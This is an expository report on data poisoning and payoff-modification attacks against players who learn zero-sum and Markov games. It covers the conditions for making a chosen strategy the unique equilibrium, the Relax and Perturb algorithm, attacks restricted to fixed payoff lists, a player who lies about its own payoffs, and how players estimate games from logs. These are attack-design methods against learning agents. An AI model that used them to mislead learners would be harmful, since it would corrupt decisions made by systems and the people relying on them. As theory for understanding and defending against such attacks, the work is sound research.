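# Data poisoning against players who learn a game from data

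## The question and the games it concerns

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Players who do not know the payoffs can estimate them from data, such as a log of earlier matches. In a data poisoning attack, someone changes the data a learner learns from, but not the learner or the thing it learns about. An attacker who edits the log can lead the players to prepare for a game whose payoffs differ from those of the game they will actually play.

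How much such an attacker can achieve is at least partly an open question. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (ICML 2024) proved that someone who rewrites the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game and gives the players the new payoffs can make almost any chosen pair of strategies the game's only equilibrium. The last of their four directions for future research is data poisoning, "where the players learn the true game from observational data", which they expect to raise "interesting theoretical and algorithmic questions".

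They give it only that one sentence, but four of the six had already worked on the problem. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, worked out how to edit a record so that each of two players settles on an action the attacker chooses. They also held that such an attacker cannot, in general, make players settle on strategies that involve chance. Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, a doctoral dissertation that brings the two projects together, gives this obstacle as the reason for turning to players who know their payoffs exactly. The fourth direction therefore returns to a problem that the group had partly addressed and then left, and much of the difficulty lies in the strategies that involve chance.

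### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which chance matters. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1 from player 2, and if they differ, player 1 loses 1. These are player 1's payoffs:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Such a table is called a payoff matrix. One matrix is enough for both players because the game is zero-sum, meaning player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains.

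A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If both players show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails, then player 1 gains by switching to tails too, and so on. A mixed strategy picks among several actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Then heads earns player 1 an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2q. At q = 0.6, heads earns 0.2 and tails −0.2, so player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would do better with a different q. The two actions earn the same only at q = 1/2, and the same calculation for player 2 gives player 1 a probability of 1/2 as well.

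That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a joint strategy from which no player gains by deviating alone. If R is the payoff matrix and p and q are the two players' lists of probabilities, player 1's expected payoff is pᵀRq. The pair is an equilibrium when changing p alone cannot increase this payoff and changing q alone cannot decrease it. The expected payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game. Matching pennies has value 0, so it is fair, but some games favor one player. A simplified version of two-finger Morra, an old guessing game, has the payoffs 2 and −3 in its first row and −3 and 4 in its second. At equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses an average of 1/12 per round.

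A mixed equilibrium depends on exact ties between actions. When player 2 plays half and half, every strategy of player 1 earns exactly 0, so player 1 has no reason to prefer half and half to any other strategy. Slightly different payoffs would move the equilibrium.

Small games like these also model more concrete contests. In their work on poisoned records, Wu and colleagues treat matching pennies as a penalty kick in soccer and suggest that an attacker might want more goals or fewer. In the paper on rewriting payoffs, Wu and colleagues describe two firms that bottle water from the same spring and compete for market share. Only one firm has a filter, and at equilibrium each pollutes the spring half of the time. A government would prefer that neither did. In all these models, the attacker is an outsider who wants a different outcome, not one of the players. This report uses "attacker" for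 both regulators and saboteurs because the mathematics is the same.

### Games over several periods

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov game as the sequential extension of a one-shot game. The game runs for a fixed number of periods, called the horizon H. In each period, the players are in some state and choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action determines both the payoff and the chances of each possible next state. A strategy, usually called a policy, gives an action (or a mixture of actions) for every state and period.

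A sensible player looks beyond the immediate payoff. The Q function does the bookkeeping. For period h, state s and actions a and b, it is

Qₕ(s, a, b) = Rₕ(s, a, b) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a, b) · Vₕ₊₁(s′)

where R is the payoff now, P is the chance of moving to state s′, V is the value of the game from s′ onwards if both players play an equilibrium there, and the sum runs over all next states. After the last period there is nothing left to win, so V is 0 and Q equals R. One therefore computes Q backwards, from the last period to the first.

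Take a game of two periods. In the first, the players play matching pennies with the payoffs above. If player 1 shows heads and player 2 tails, they move to a "rich" state; after any other result they move to a "plain" one. In the plain state they play matching pennies again, which has value 0. In the rich state they play matching pennies with 3 added to every payoff. The extra 3 does not change how anybody should play, but it raises the value to 3. Adding these values to the first-period payoffs gives the Q function for the first period:

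| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

Now there is a pure equilibrium in which both players show heads. Player 2 loses 1 this way but would lose 2 in the long run by showing tails, because Player 2 would win the first round and then lose more in the rich state. Showing tails would lower Player 1's payoff from 1 to −1.

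In the complete solution, both players choose heads in the first period and mix their two actions equally in either state of the second. This is a Markov perfect equilibrium, a policy pair that is a Nash equilibrium in every state and period. It prescribes play even in the rich state, which the players never reach if they follow it. Wu and colleagues reject the alternative of writing the whole Markov game as one matrix and looking for ordinary Nash equilibria, because such equilibria can require players to commit to implausible behaviour in states that play never reaches, and because the matrix would be too large to work with.

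In this example, an attacker can change how the players act in the first period without altering any first-period records. Suppose the players learn the game from a log, and the attacker lowers every recorded payoff in the rich state by 2. The players then value the rich state at 1 instead of 3, and the top right entry of the Q table falls from 2 to 0. The pure equilibrium disappears, and in the first period player 1 shows heads with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3.

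### Why the target must be the only equilibrium

The target is the joint strategy that the attacker wants the players to adopt, whether or not it is an equilibrium of the true game. Making the target an equilibrium of the game the players believe they are playing is not enough, because a game can have several equilibria and the players may settle on another one.

Lowering the rich state's payoffs by 1 instead of 2 in the example makes the top row of the Q table 1 and 1. Heads and heads is still an equilibrium, but player 2 now does equally well with tails or any mixture of the two, so one program for finding equilibria may return heads where another returns tails. The full version of two-finger Morra, with four actions per player, has infinitely many equilibria even without tampering. Wu and colleagues note that each player may use the second action with any probability from 4/7 to 3/5 and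 the third action the rest of the time.

The equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) points out, so a blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and a game with two has infinitely many. All of them have the same value, so players lose nothing by picking one over another, and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer the attacker's target. This is why the attacker needs the target to be the only equilibrium. Players who correctly solve the game they believe they are playing will then find it, whatever method they use and however they break ties.

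Wu and colleagues prove in their poisoning paper that a pure target in a zero-sum game is the only equilibrium exactly when each player would strictly lose by deviating from it while the other player does not. One direction has a short proof. In a zero-sum game, players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, so if a second one existed, one player could switch to a strategy from it while the other stayed put, and lose nothing, which contradicts the strict loss. The argument fails outside zero-sum games. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have two equilibria, both keeping left or both keeping right, and a driver who deviates alone from either one is worse off. Wu and colleagues say they restrict this part of the work to two-player zero-sum games because uniqueness is hard to characterise in general games.

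None of this arises for a single learner in an environment without opponents. Such a learner has a deterministic optimal policy, and an attacker only needs to make the target policy better than the others. Methods for poisoning a single learner therefore do not carry over directly to games.

### What the attacker sees, changes and pays

An attacker can interfere with players at three different points, and results for one do not automatically hold for the others.

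In game modification, the attacker gives the players altered payoffs, which they take as exact. The attacker sees the original payoff matrices and the chances of moving between states, but may change only the payoffs. Wu and colleagues consider two ways of penalizing these changes. The penalty may apply once to every change in the published matrix, in proportion to its size, or in every round to the difference between the original and altered payoffs of the actions the players take.

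The two charges can differ a great deal. Suppose the target in one-shot matching pennies is that both players show heads. The attacker can raise player 1's payoff for heads against tails from −1 to 1.01. Player 1 still prefers heads, and player 2 now does too. The one-time charge is 2.01, and the per-round charge is zero because the players never reach the altered entry. The attacker could instead lower the payoff for heads against heads from 1 to 0 and raise the one for heads against tails to 0.01. The one-time charge is again 2.01, but the per-round charge is 1.

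Poisoning a finished record leaves the true game unchanged. The attacker sees the whole record, which lists states, joint actions and payoffs, and changes the recorded payoffs before the players receive it. Wu and colleagues require the attacker to have a good enough idea of which games the players might consider plausible after reading the record, but not to know their exact learning method. The size of an attack is usually measured as the sum of all absolute changes to recorded payoffs, so long records take larger attacks. If players estimate each payoff by its average, and the record contains 100 rounds of heads against tails, moving that average by 2.01 requires changes totaling 201.

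Data poisoning also differs from game modification in which game the players end up playing. After game modification, they play the altered game, and the target is a good strategy in it. Data poisoning leaves them playing the original game with strategies fitted to a false one. For example, if poisoned data leads both players to show heads in matching pennies, they are not in equilibrium in the original game, and player 2 loses every round.

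Finally, the players may learn by playing. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives an example without an attacker, in which two players repeat a Markov game over many episodes. They know neither its payoffs nor the chances of moving between states, and learn both as they go. An attacker can alter the feedback in such a process. In a model by Yuzhe Ma, Young Wu and Xiaojin Zhu, included in Wu's dissertation, the attacker knows the original game and roughly how fast the players learn. Before each round, the attacker sets the payoffs for every joint action. The players then act, and each sees only their own result.

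In this model, the attacker's cost depends only on changes to the payoffs of the actions that the players take. Success is also defined more loosely, because learners must try other actions before they settle. The attacker wants both the number of rounds spent away from the target and the total cost to grow more slowly than the number of rounds played. The attacker aims for a dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each player's action is best whatever the others do. This condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium and suits players who cannot see one another's moves.

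The possible targets that Wu and colleagues mention are trading programs that learn from historical prices, soccer robots that train on logged play, and Go and chess programs that study past games. Wu adds traffic, where a third party might want to make autonomous vehicles behave abnormally. These are hypothetical examples given as motivation, and Wu and colleagues write that nobody had investigated the threat in such applications. The theorems on installing a Nash equilibrium also don't fit every example, since they concern two players with finitely many states and actions, and a stock market has far more than two traders. Wu and colleagues' experiments on poisoned records use rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

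## Changing a game whose payoffs the players are told

Wu and colleagues treat game modification as an optimization problem. The attacker starts from the original payoff matrix R° and a target (p, q), where p and q list the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions. The attacker also picks a range for the value of the new game and must keep every payoff between −b and b, for some bound b. Among the matrices that meet both limits and have (p, q) as their only equilibrium, the attacker looks for the R that differs least from R°.

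A saboteur can use the value range to favor one player, and a well-meaning designer can use it to make an unfair game fair. The target may be mixed, and Wu and colleagues suggest a saboteur might well prefer a mixed target, because most games have mixed equilibria and players may grow suspicious if the game they receive has a pure one.

### When the target is the only equilibrium

A solver cannot work directly with the requirement that an equilibrium be unique. Wu and colleagues therefore translate it into a tie condition and an invertibility condition on the numbers in R, and prove that the target is the only equilibrium exactly when both hold.

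The tie condition concerns what each action earns against the opponent's target strategy. The support of a strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. If v is the value of the game, every action in player 1's support must earn exactly v against q, and every other action must earn strictly less:

(Rq)ᵢ = v if pᵢ > 0, and (Rq)ᵢ < v if pᵢ = 0

Player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low, so the inequality turns around:

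(pᵀR)ⱼ = v if qⱼ > 0, and (pᵀR)ⱼ > v if qⱼ = 0

If the actions in the support earned different payoffs, a player would drop any worse action and stop mixing as before. The strict inequalities keep the unused actions out of every equilibrium. If an unused action also earned v, some other equilibrium would use it, by a classical result of Goldman and Tucker.

Ties alone do not guarantee that the target is the only equilibrium. Suppose a game has two actions per player and all four payoffs are 0, and the target is for each player to choose each action with probability one half. Every action earns 0 and the target uses every action, so the tie condition holds. But every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching.

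The invertibility condition rules such games out. Take only the payoffs between supported actions, add a column of −1s on the right and a row of 1s at the bottom, and put 0 in the corner. For matching pennies with the half-and-half target, this bordered matrix is:

| | Heads | Tails | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Border** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix contains the coefficients of a system of linear equations whose unknowns are player 2's probabilities and the value v. The upper rows require each action that player 1 plays with positive probability to earn an expected payoff of v, and the bottom row requires player 2's probabilities to add up to 1. If the matrix is invertible, the system has exactly one solution.

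The border is necessary because a game with only one equilibrium can have a payoff matrix that is not invertible. The payoff matrix of matching pennies, for example, has determinant 0, but the bordered matrix has determinant 4. When both players mix two actions, with payoffs a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the bordered determinant is a − b − c + d, which is 0 for the all-zero game.

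For the first direction of the proof, suppose that the tie condition holds but the bordered matrix is not invertible. Then at least one player, say player 2, can shift some probability between supported actions without changing the payoff of any of player 1's supported actions. If the shift is small enough, all the probabilities stay positive and player 1's unused actions stay strictly worse. Neither player then has a reason to deviate, so the result is a second equilibrium.

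Now suppose that both conditions hold and that there is another equilibrium, in which player 2 plays q′. Combining strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium, so p and q′ also form one. The strict inequalities then imply that q′ uses no action outside q's support, and the actions in p's support must all tie against q′. So q′ solves the same linear equations as q, and because those equations have only one solution, q′ equals q. The same argument works for player 1.

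### Which targets an attacker can install

An invertible matrix is square, so the two players' supports must be the same size. For example, no attacker can make "player 1 always shows heads, player 2 mixes half and half" the only equilibrium of a game. Player 2 mixes only if heads and tails give player 2 the same payoff against player 1's heads. If player 1 strictly prefers heads, player 2 can then show heads slightly more than half the time, and the result is another equilibrium.

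Wu and colleagues prove that game modification is possible if and only if the two supports are equally large and the chosen value range contains a number strictly between −b and b. The value cannot be b itself because payoffs are at most b, so their average equals b only if they all do. Player 2's unused actions would then have to give player 1 more than b, which is impossible. If player 2 had no unused actions, all the supported payoffs would be equal and would not determine the probabilities.

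The original game affects only how much the attacker must change the payoffs, not whether this condition holds. The theorem assumes that the players take the payoffs as exact, since small errors would move a mixed equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues prove that the condition suffices by building a suitable game from scratch, which they call extended rock-paper-scissors. The supported actions form a circle. When player 1 uses action i, it loses c/(pᵢqⱼ) if player 2's action j is the next one around the circle and wins c/(pᵢqⱼ) if j is the one after that. Other pairs of supported actions pay 0, and the constant c keeps all payoffs between −1 and 1. Against q, player 1 meets each action j with probability qⱼ, so its expected loss and expected gain are both c/pᵢ, and every supported action has an expected payoff of 0. A player who leaves the support while the other stays in it loses 1.

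The game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors if the target gives three actions probability 1/3 each, and matching pennies if it gives two actions probability 1/2 each. The game has value 0, and the attacker can reach any other value within the bounds by scaling the payoffs down and adding a constant.

### The Relax and Perturb algorithm

Extended rock-paper-scissors may differ greatly from the original game, so installing it could require large changes to the payoffs. To find a smaller change, the attacker must search all games that meet both conditions. The tie condition is easy to handle because p and q are fixed, so the constraints are linear in R and v. Invertibility is harder because constraining it directly makes the problem nonconvex, and standard solvers no longer reliably find the best solution.

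Wu and colleagues get around this with an algorithm they call Relax and Perturb:

1. Drop the invertibility condition. Require each unused action to be worse by at least a margin ι, and tighten the payoff bounds by a small amount λ.
2. Find the cheapest R that satisfies these constraints. If the cost is the sum of absolute changes, this is a linear program.
3. Draw a random number t between −λ and λ, and add t times the extended rock-paper-scissors game for the target.

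The added game gives every supported action a payoff of 0 against the target, so step 3 doesn't change the ties or the value. The bordered matrix is singular only at isolated values of t, so a random draw of t makes it invertible with probability 1.

When t is negative in step 3, the added game rewards a player for leaving the support instead of penalizing them. This is harmless as long as |t| is below the margin ι, so λ should be smaller than ι, or the attacker should draw only positive numbers. Wu and colleagues omit this requirement from their theorem.

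The all-zero game shows why the algorithm guarantees only a nearly minimal cost. With half and half as the target, step 2 changes nothing because the ties already exist. Step 3 adds t times matching pennies, which changes four entries by |t| each. The attacker can make this cost as close to 0 as they like but not 0, so no modification has minimal cost. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, the cost approaches the lowest possible limit as ι and λ shrink. If the cost is the sum of absolute changes, the excess over that limit shrinks at least in proportion to the larger of ι and λ. In one game with four actions per player, the cost had converged by the time both parameters reached 0.0001.

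### What a modification costs

The one-time cost is the sum of all absolute changes. The per-round cost, which Wu and colleagues call the "forever cost", weights each change by how often the players reach it at the new equilibrium:

Σ pᵢqⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − R°ᵢⱼ|

A pure target puts all the weight on a single entry, so, as in the earlier matching pennies example, the attacker's cost per round is zero if they leave that entry alone and only raise others in its row or lower others in its column. However, if the target's payoff already equals the upper bound b, no other entry in its row can exceed it, and the attacker has to lower the target's own payoff. When a target mixes over every action, each entry has positive weight, so any change adds to the attacker's cost in every round.

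In related work on k-implementation, the third party promises payments on top of the existing payoffs. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) studies how hard it is to compute promises that minimize the most the third party might have to pay.

Simplified two-finger Morra, with 2 and −3 in the first row and −3 and 4 in the second, is a small example with a mixed target. Wu and colleagues keep its equilibrium probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12 and move the value from −1/12 to 0. The tie condition then requires 7 times the first entry plus 5 times the second to equal 0 in each row, and likewise in each column. Only multiples of one matrix satisfy this, the one with 25 and −35 in the first row and −35 and 49 in the second. The multiple closest to the original is their solution:

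| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 2.04 | −2.86 |
| **Second action** | −2.86 | 4 |

The changes add up to about 0.327. Adding 1/12 to all four payoffs would also make the game fair without moving the equilibrium, and those changes would add up to about 0.333, so the optimization reduces the total only slightly here. Both modifications change the payoff by an average of exactly 1/12 per round. No modification can make this average smaller, because the average payoff under the target has to rise by 1/12.

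The other example has five actions. Fire beats rock, paper and scissors, water loses to all three, and water beats fire:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Fire** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Water** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

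At equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three actions a ninth of the time each. Wu and colleagues want an equilibrium that is easier for people to play, with all five actions equally likely. All five must then earn the same against an opponent who chooses evenly, so the row totals must match. The totals start at 0, 0, 0, 2 and −2, and equalizing them takes payoff changes that add up to at least 4. The algorithm finds a solution with changes of exactly 4, in which water beats fire by 3 instead of 1.

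A known game, rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, also has the even equilibrium, but switching to it changes the payoffs by a total of 8. The switch amounts to reversing two results, for example fire against rock and rock against water, and each reversal changes two entries by 2 each.

Wu and colleagues also measured how the algorithm's running time changes with the size of the game. They drew random games with 2 to 512 actions per player and random targets that used one action, half of the actions or all of them. At the largest size, with 262,144 payoffs, the algorithm took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop.

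### Markov games

In a Markov game, the attacker must make the target the only equilibrium of the Q table in every state and period. Wu and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the supports are equally large in every table and the value range contains a number strictly between −Hb and Hb, where H is the number of periods. The attacker can do this without changing the chances of moving between states.

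The algorithm also works for games with multiple states and periods. Once the attacker has fixed the target, the earlier Q tables depend linearly on the values of later states, so a single program with linear constraints covers the whole game. Step 3 draws a separate random number for each state and period. The added games all have value 0, so a perturbation in a late period does not affect earlier periods. In tests on random games with ten states, two actions per player and up to 512 periods, the solutions met both conditions.

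Wu and colleagues remark that the program can be broken into small problems and solved backwards from the last period if the cost is a sum over states and periods and the attacker does not restrict the value. Several of the same researchers later warned in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that working backwards can miss the lowest-cost solution and can even suggest, wrongly, that none exists.

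The later view is correct. Suppose that to install a pure target in the first period, the attacker must make ten of player 2's alternatives worse by 1 each, and that all ten lead to the same later state, where the players play matching pennies. The attacker could change the ten first-period payoffs, for a total change of 10. Adding 1 to all four payoffs in the later state has the same effect with a total change of only 4, since player 2 then loses 1 more by going there. An attacker who starts with the last period would miss this option, because the later state already has the right equilibrium and the attacker would leave it unchanged.

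### Strict equilibria and recommendations

Even when the target is a game's only equilibrium, a player may lose nothing by deviating from it. In matching pennies, for example, a player whose opponent picks heads or tails with equal probability does just as well on average by always showing heads. McMahan and colleagues instead look for strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Their results cover any finite number of players and do not require a zero-sum game.

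A strict Nash equilibrium cannot be mixed, because players mix only between actions with equal expected payoffs. McMahan and colleagues therefore also consider correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, a traffic light shows one driver green and the other red half of the time, and the reverse the other half.

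McMahan and colleagues show that a designer can make such a scheme strict exactly when, for every player, any two actions the mediator might recommend carry different information about what the others will do. Traffic lights meet this condition because a driver who sees green knows the other driver has red, and a driver who sees red knows the other has green. Two independent coin tosses don't meet it, because each player's recommendation carries no information about the other's, so a player who strictly prefers heads when told "heads" also prefers heads when told "tails".

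The requirement is weaker for coarse correlated equilibria, in which players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. It is enough that, for each player who could receive more than one recommendation, at least two of those recommendations carry different information. Independent coin tosses still do not meet this requirement.

McMahan and colleagues show that a qualifying scheme can be strict by constructing payoffs for it. In the traffic example, both drivers get 1 if one goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise, so a driver who ignores the light gets 0 instead of 1. But the game also has strict equilibria in which one driver always goes and the other always stops. The designer therefore has to announce the recommendation and rely on each player expecting the others to follow it, which suits a traffic authority better than an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

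A strict equilibrium also gives the attacker some protection against players who accept any action that earns within some tolerance of the best one, provided the loss from deviating exceeds that tolerance. McMahan and colleagues show that if payoffs lie between −B and B, a designer can make the loss from leaving a pure target as large as 2B by setting the payoff to B for the target action and −B for everything else. In a zero-sum game, the largest loss the attacker can guarantee for both players at once is B, because the target's payoff has to lie between the other entries in its column and those in its row.

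Even this protection is partial, because a player who uses the target action 99% of the time loses only a hundredth as much as one who never uses it, and so may stay within the tolerance. The guarantee for pure targets therefore assumes that a player who deviates stops using the target action entirely.

### Payoffs from a fixed list

Some modified payoffs would be hard to explain to the players. In the five-action game, the cheaper solution has water beating fire by 3, although every other win, loss or draw is worth 1, −1 or 0. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires every new payoff to come from a finite list, such as −1, 0 and 1, both to avoid this problem and because odd payoffs may reveal an attack.

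Han and colleagues consider only pure targets. In a zero-sum game, the target's payoff must be higher than the others in its column and lower than the others in its row, so the list needs at least three values, and three are always enough. For games that need not be zero-sum, they aim for a dominant strategy equilibrium. Two values are enough for this, because each player can get the higher value for the target action and the lower value for any other.

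When every payoff must be −1, 0 or 1, making both players show heads in matching pennies requires two changes. The payoff for heads against heads has to fall from 1 to the middle value, 0, and the payoff for heads against tails has to rise from −1 to 1. These changes of 1 and 2 give a one-time cost of 3, compared with just over 2 for unrestricted payoffs. The attacker also incurs a cost of 1 in every round, because the players now reach an altered entry.

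However, a finite list of allowed payoffs makes the smallest sufficient change easier to find. Relax and Perturb needs a margin because one continuous payoff can be below another by an arbitrarily small amount, whereas on a list the smallest step down is to the next value. Han and colleagues' algorithm tries each listed value for the target's payoff, sets every other entry to the nearest listed value compatible with it, and keeps the result that changes the payoffs least. This gives an exact optimum, which may not be unique. If the original payoffs are 0 and 2 in the first row and 0 and 0 in the second, the attacker can install the top left entry with a total change of 1, either by raising it to 1 or by lowering the entry below it to −1.

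They tested the method on random games with six actions per player and ten allowed values. In every trial, the target was the only Nash equilibrium, and the costs matched those from a general-purpose integer program. They also note that in a zero-sum game, a strict pure target is also the only correlated equilibrium and the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so the attack works whichever of these the players look for.

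An attacker cannot install most mixed targets, however, when only a few payoff values are allowed. With two actions per player and three allowed payoffs, there are only 3⁴ = 81 possible payoff matrices. Each matrix can make at most one strategy pair the unique equilibrium, so the attacker can install at most 81 of the infinitely many pairs. The claim that almost any target is possible depends on payoffs that can take any value in a range.

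### A player who misreports its own payoffs

So far the attacker has been an outsider who can change what both players believe about their payoffs. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who is one of the players and can lie only about their own payoffs. The other player, the victim, knows their own payoffs but has to rely on reports about the attacker's. An auction bidder who spreads false information about their intended bid would be in a similar position.

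In their example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. Each cell lists the victim's payoff and then the attacker's:

| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim: up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim: down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants the top left cell, but the victim has no reason to play up. If both know the true payoffs, the only pure equilibrium is down and left, which gives the victim 1 and the attacker 0. There are also mixed equilibria, in which the attacker plays left at least half the time, but the victim still plays down and the attacker still gets 0.

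Now the attacker claims to earn 1 from right and 0 from left, whatever the victim does. If this were true, right would be a dominant strategy. A victim who believes the claim and expects the attacker to act rationally plays up, the best response to right. The attacker then plays left and gets 5, while the victim gets 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, because the victim would rather play down in the true game and the attacker would rather play right in the fake one.

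Finding the best lie of any kind is complicated, so McMahan and colleagues restrict the attacker to lies that make one action look dominant, although a more elaborate lie might earn more. This leaves a limited number of options in each state. For each action, the attacker works out how the victim would respond if it were dominant, then chooses their own best reply, assuming the victim breaks ties in the way that is worst for the attacker. The attacker then uses the lie that earns the most. In a Markov game, the attacker repeats this process backwards from the last period, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

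The attack relies on the victim's assumption that opponents are rational, which McMahan and colleagues describe as standard in multi-agent learning. A victim can instead ignore the report and choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In the example, the victim would play up and down half the time each, which guarantees 1/2 on average. The attacker still plays left and earns 2.5. The victim therefore gets more than they would by believing the lie, but less than the 1 they would get if both players knew the truth.

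This attack does not work in a game that both players know to be zero-sum. The victim can calculate the attacker's payoffs by changing the sign of their own, so the attacker has nothing to misreport.

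## How players estimate a game from recorded play

The effect of an edited record on the players' choices depends on how they estimate the game from the record and how much they trust their estimates.

### From a record to an estimated game

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a record as a set of episodes, each H periods long. Each entry covers one period, and the next entry shows which state the players moved to. Some players may see only part of the record. A player who sees only their own actions and payoffs cannot fill in a payoff matrix, because their payoffs also depend on the opponent's actions. Wu and colleagues assume that players see every joint action but only their own payoffs, which in a zero-sum game is equivalent to seeing the full record.

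The simplest estimate of a payoff is the average of its recorded values. Suppose two players have a record of ten rounds of matching pennies in which the stakes varied, so that the true payoffs of 1 and −1 hold only on average:

| Player 1, player 2 | Recorded payoffs to player 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, heads** | 1.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Heads, tails** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Tails, heads** | −1.3, −0.9, −1.2, −1.0 | −1.1 |
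| **Tails, tails** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages form the estimated payoff matrix:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1.1 | 1.5 |

At the equilibrium of this matrix, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.65, player 2 shows heads with probability 0.5, and player 1 expects to win 0.2 per round. In the true game, player 1 would lose an average of 0.3 per round with this strategy against an opponent who always shows tails. The error comes from chance alone, since nobody has tampered with the record.

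In a Markov game, the players also estimate the chance of each move between states, using the share of recorded cases in which it happened. If Nₕ(s, a, b) is the number of times the record shows actions a and b in state s and period h, the estimates are

R̂ₕ(s, a, b) = (sum of the recorded payoffs) / Nₕ(s, a, b)

P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a, b) = (number of those cases followed by s′) / Nₕ(s, a, b)

If a joint action never appears in the data, Wu and colleagues have the players assign it a payoff of 0 and treat all next states as equally likely. The players then compute the Q function from the estimates, working backwards from the last period.

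In the earlier two-period game, heads against tails led to a rich state worth 3, and every other result led to a plain state worth 0. Suppose now that the move to the rich state is uncertain, and that it followed three out of four recorded rounds of heads against tails. If the payoff estimates are exact, the estimated Q value of heads against tails in the first period is −1 + (3/4) · 3 + (1/4) · 0 = 1.25. The estimated Q table is unique even if the estimated game has several equilibria, because they all have the same value.

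### Confidence radii and cautious players

An average of four observations deserves more trust than a single one. The confidence radius ρ is how far a true payoff may lie from its estimate, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. Wu and colleagues give a standard choice for payoffs between −b and b:

ρ = 2b · √( log(H · |S| · |A| / δ) / N )

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions, N the number of observations, and δ the risk the players tolerate of at least one estimate being off by more than its radius. The players need a lot of data to get a small radius. For one round of matching pennies with payoffs between −3 and 3 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 12.6/√N, so a radius of 0.5 takes around 630 observations of each joint action.

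For simplicity, let ρ be 1/√N. The radius is then 0.5 for the two joint actions that appear four times and 1 for the two that appear once. The payoff for heads against heads can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4, and the payoff for heads against tails anywhere from −1.5 to 0.5. The true game fits these ranges, but so do games with a payoff of 0.4 for heads against heads and 0.5 for heads against tails, in which the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads.

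Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, propose that players guard against such errors by assuming the worst about whatever the record leaves uncertain. Player 1 wants high payoffs and so subtracts an uncertainty bonus from every estimate. Player 2 wants player 1's payoffs to be low and so adds the bonus. Researchers often call the two adjusted tables pessimistic and optimistic, although each is pessimistic for the player who uses it.

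With the radii above as bonuses, player 1 solves the matrix with 0.4 and −1.5 in its first row and −1.6 and 0.5 in its second. Player 1 then shows heads with probability 0.525, and the value is −0.55. Player 2 solves the matrix with 1.4 and 0.5 in its first row and −0.6 and 2.5 in its second, and shows heads and tails with equal probability, for a value of 0.95. As long as the true payoffs lie within the radii, player 1 averages at least −0.55 and player 2 loses at most 0.95 on average, whatever the opponent does. In this example, using the bonuses also happens to bring player 1 much closer to the true equilibrium than plain averaging did.

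### The plausible set

Because the attacker need not know which of these methods the players use, Wu and colleagues work with the plausible set, which contains every game the players might take to be the true one, given their data. The attacker assumes only that the players will play an equilibrium of some game in this set.

For players who use plain averages, the plausible set contains a single game. Cautious players of Cui and Du's type solve two games, one with the bonuses subtracted and one with them added. Other players may choose any game within the confidence radii, so their plausible set is a box with one dimension for each payoff, each 2ρ long. For the ten rounds above, the box has four dimensions, two of length 1 and two of length 2, and the two adjusted matrices are opposite corners.

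Some players estimate from only part of the record. Cui and Du's first algorithm randomly splits the record into H parts and uses a different part for each period, so that the estimates for different periods are statistically independent. An attacker who sees the whole record cannot tell how it will be split. If players used a random half of the four payoffs for heads against heads, their average could range from 0.55 to 1.25. Wu and colleagues also use a box for this case, centered on the average of the full record and wide enough to contain the average of a random part with high probability.

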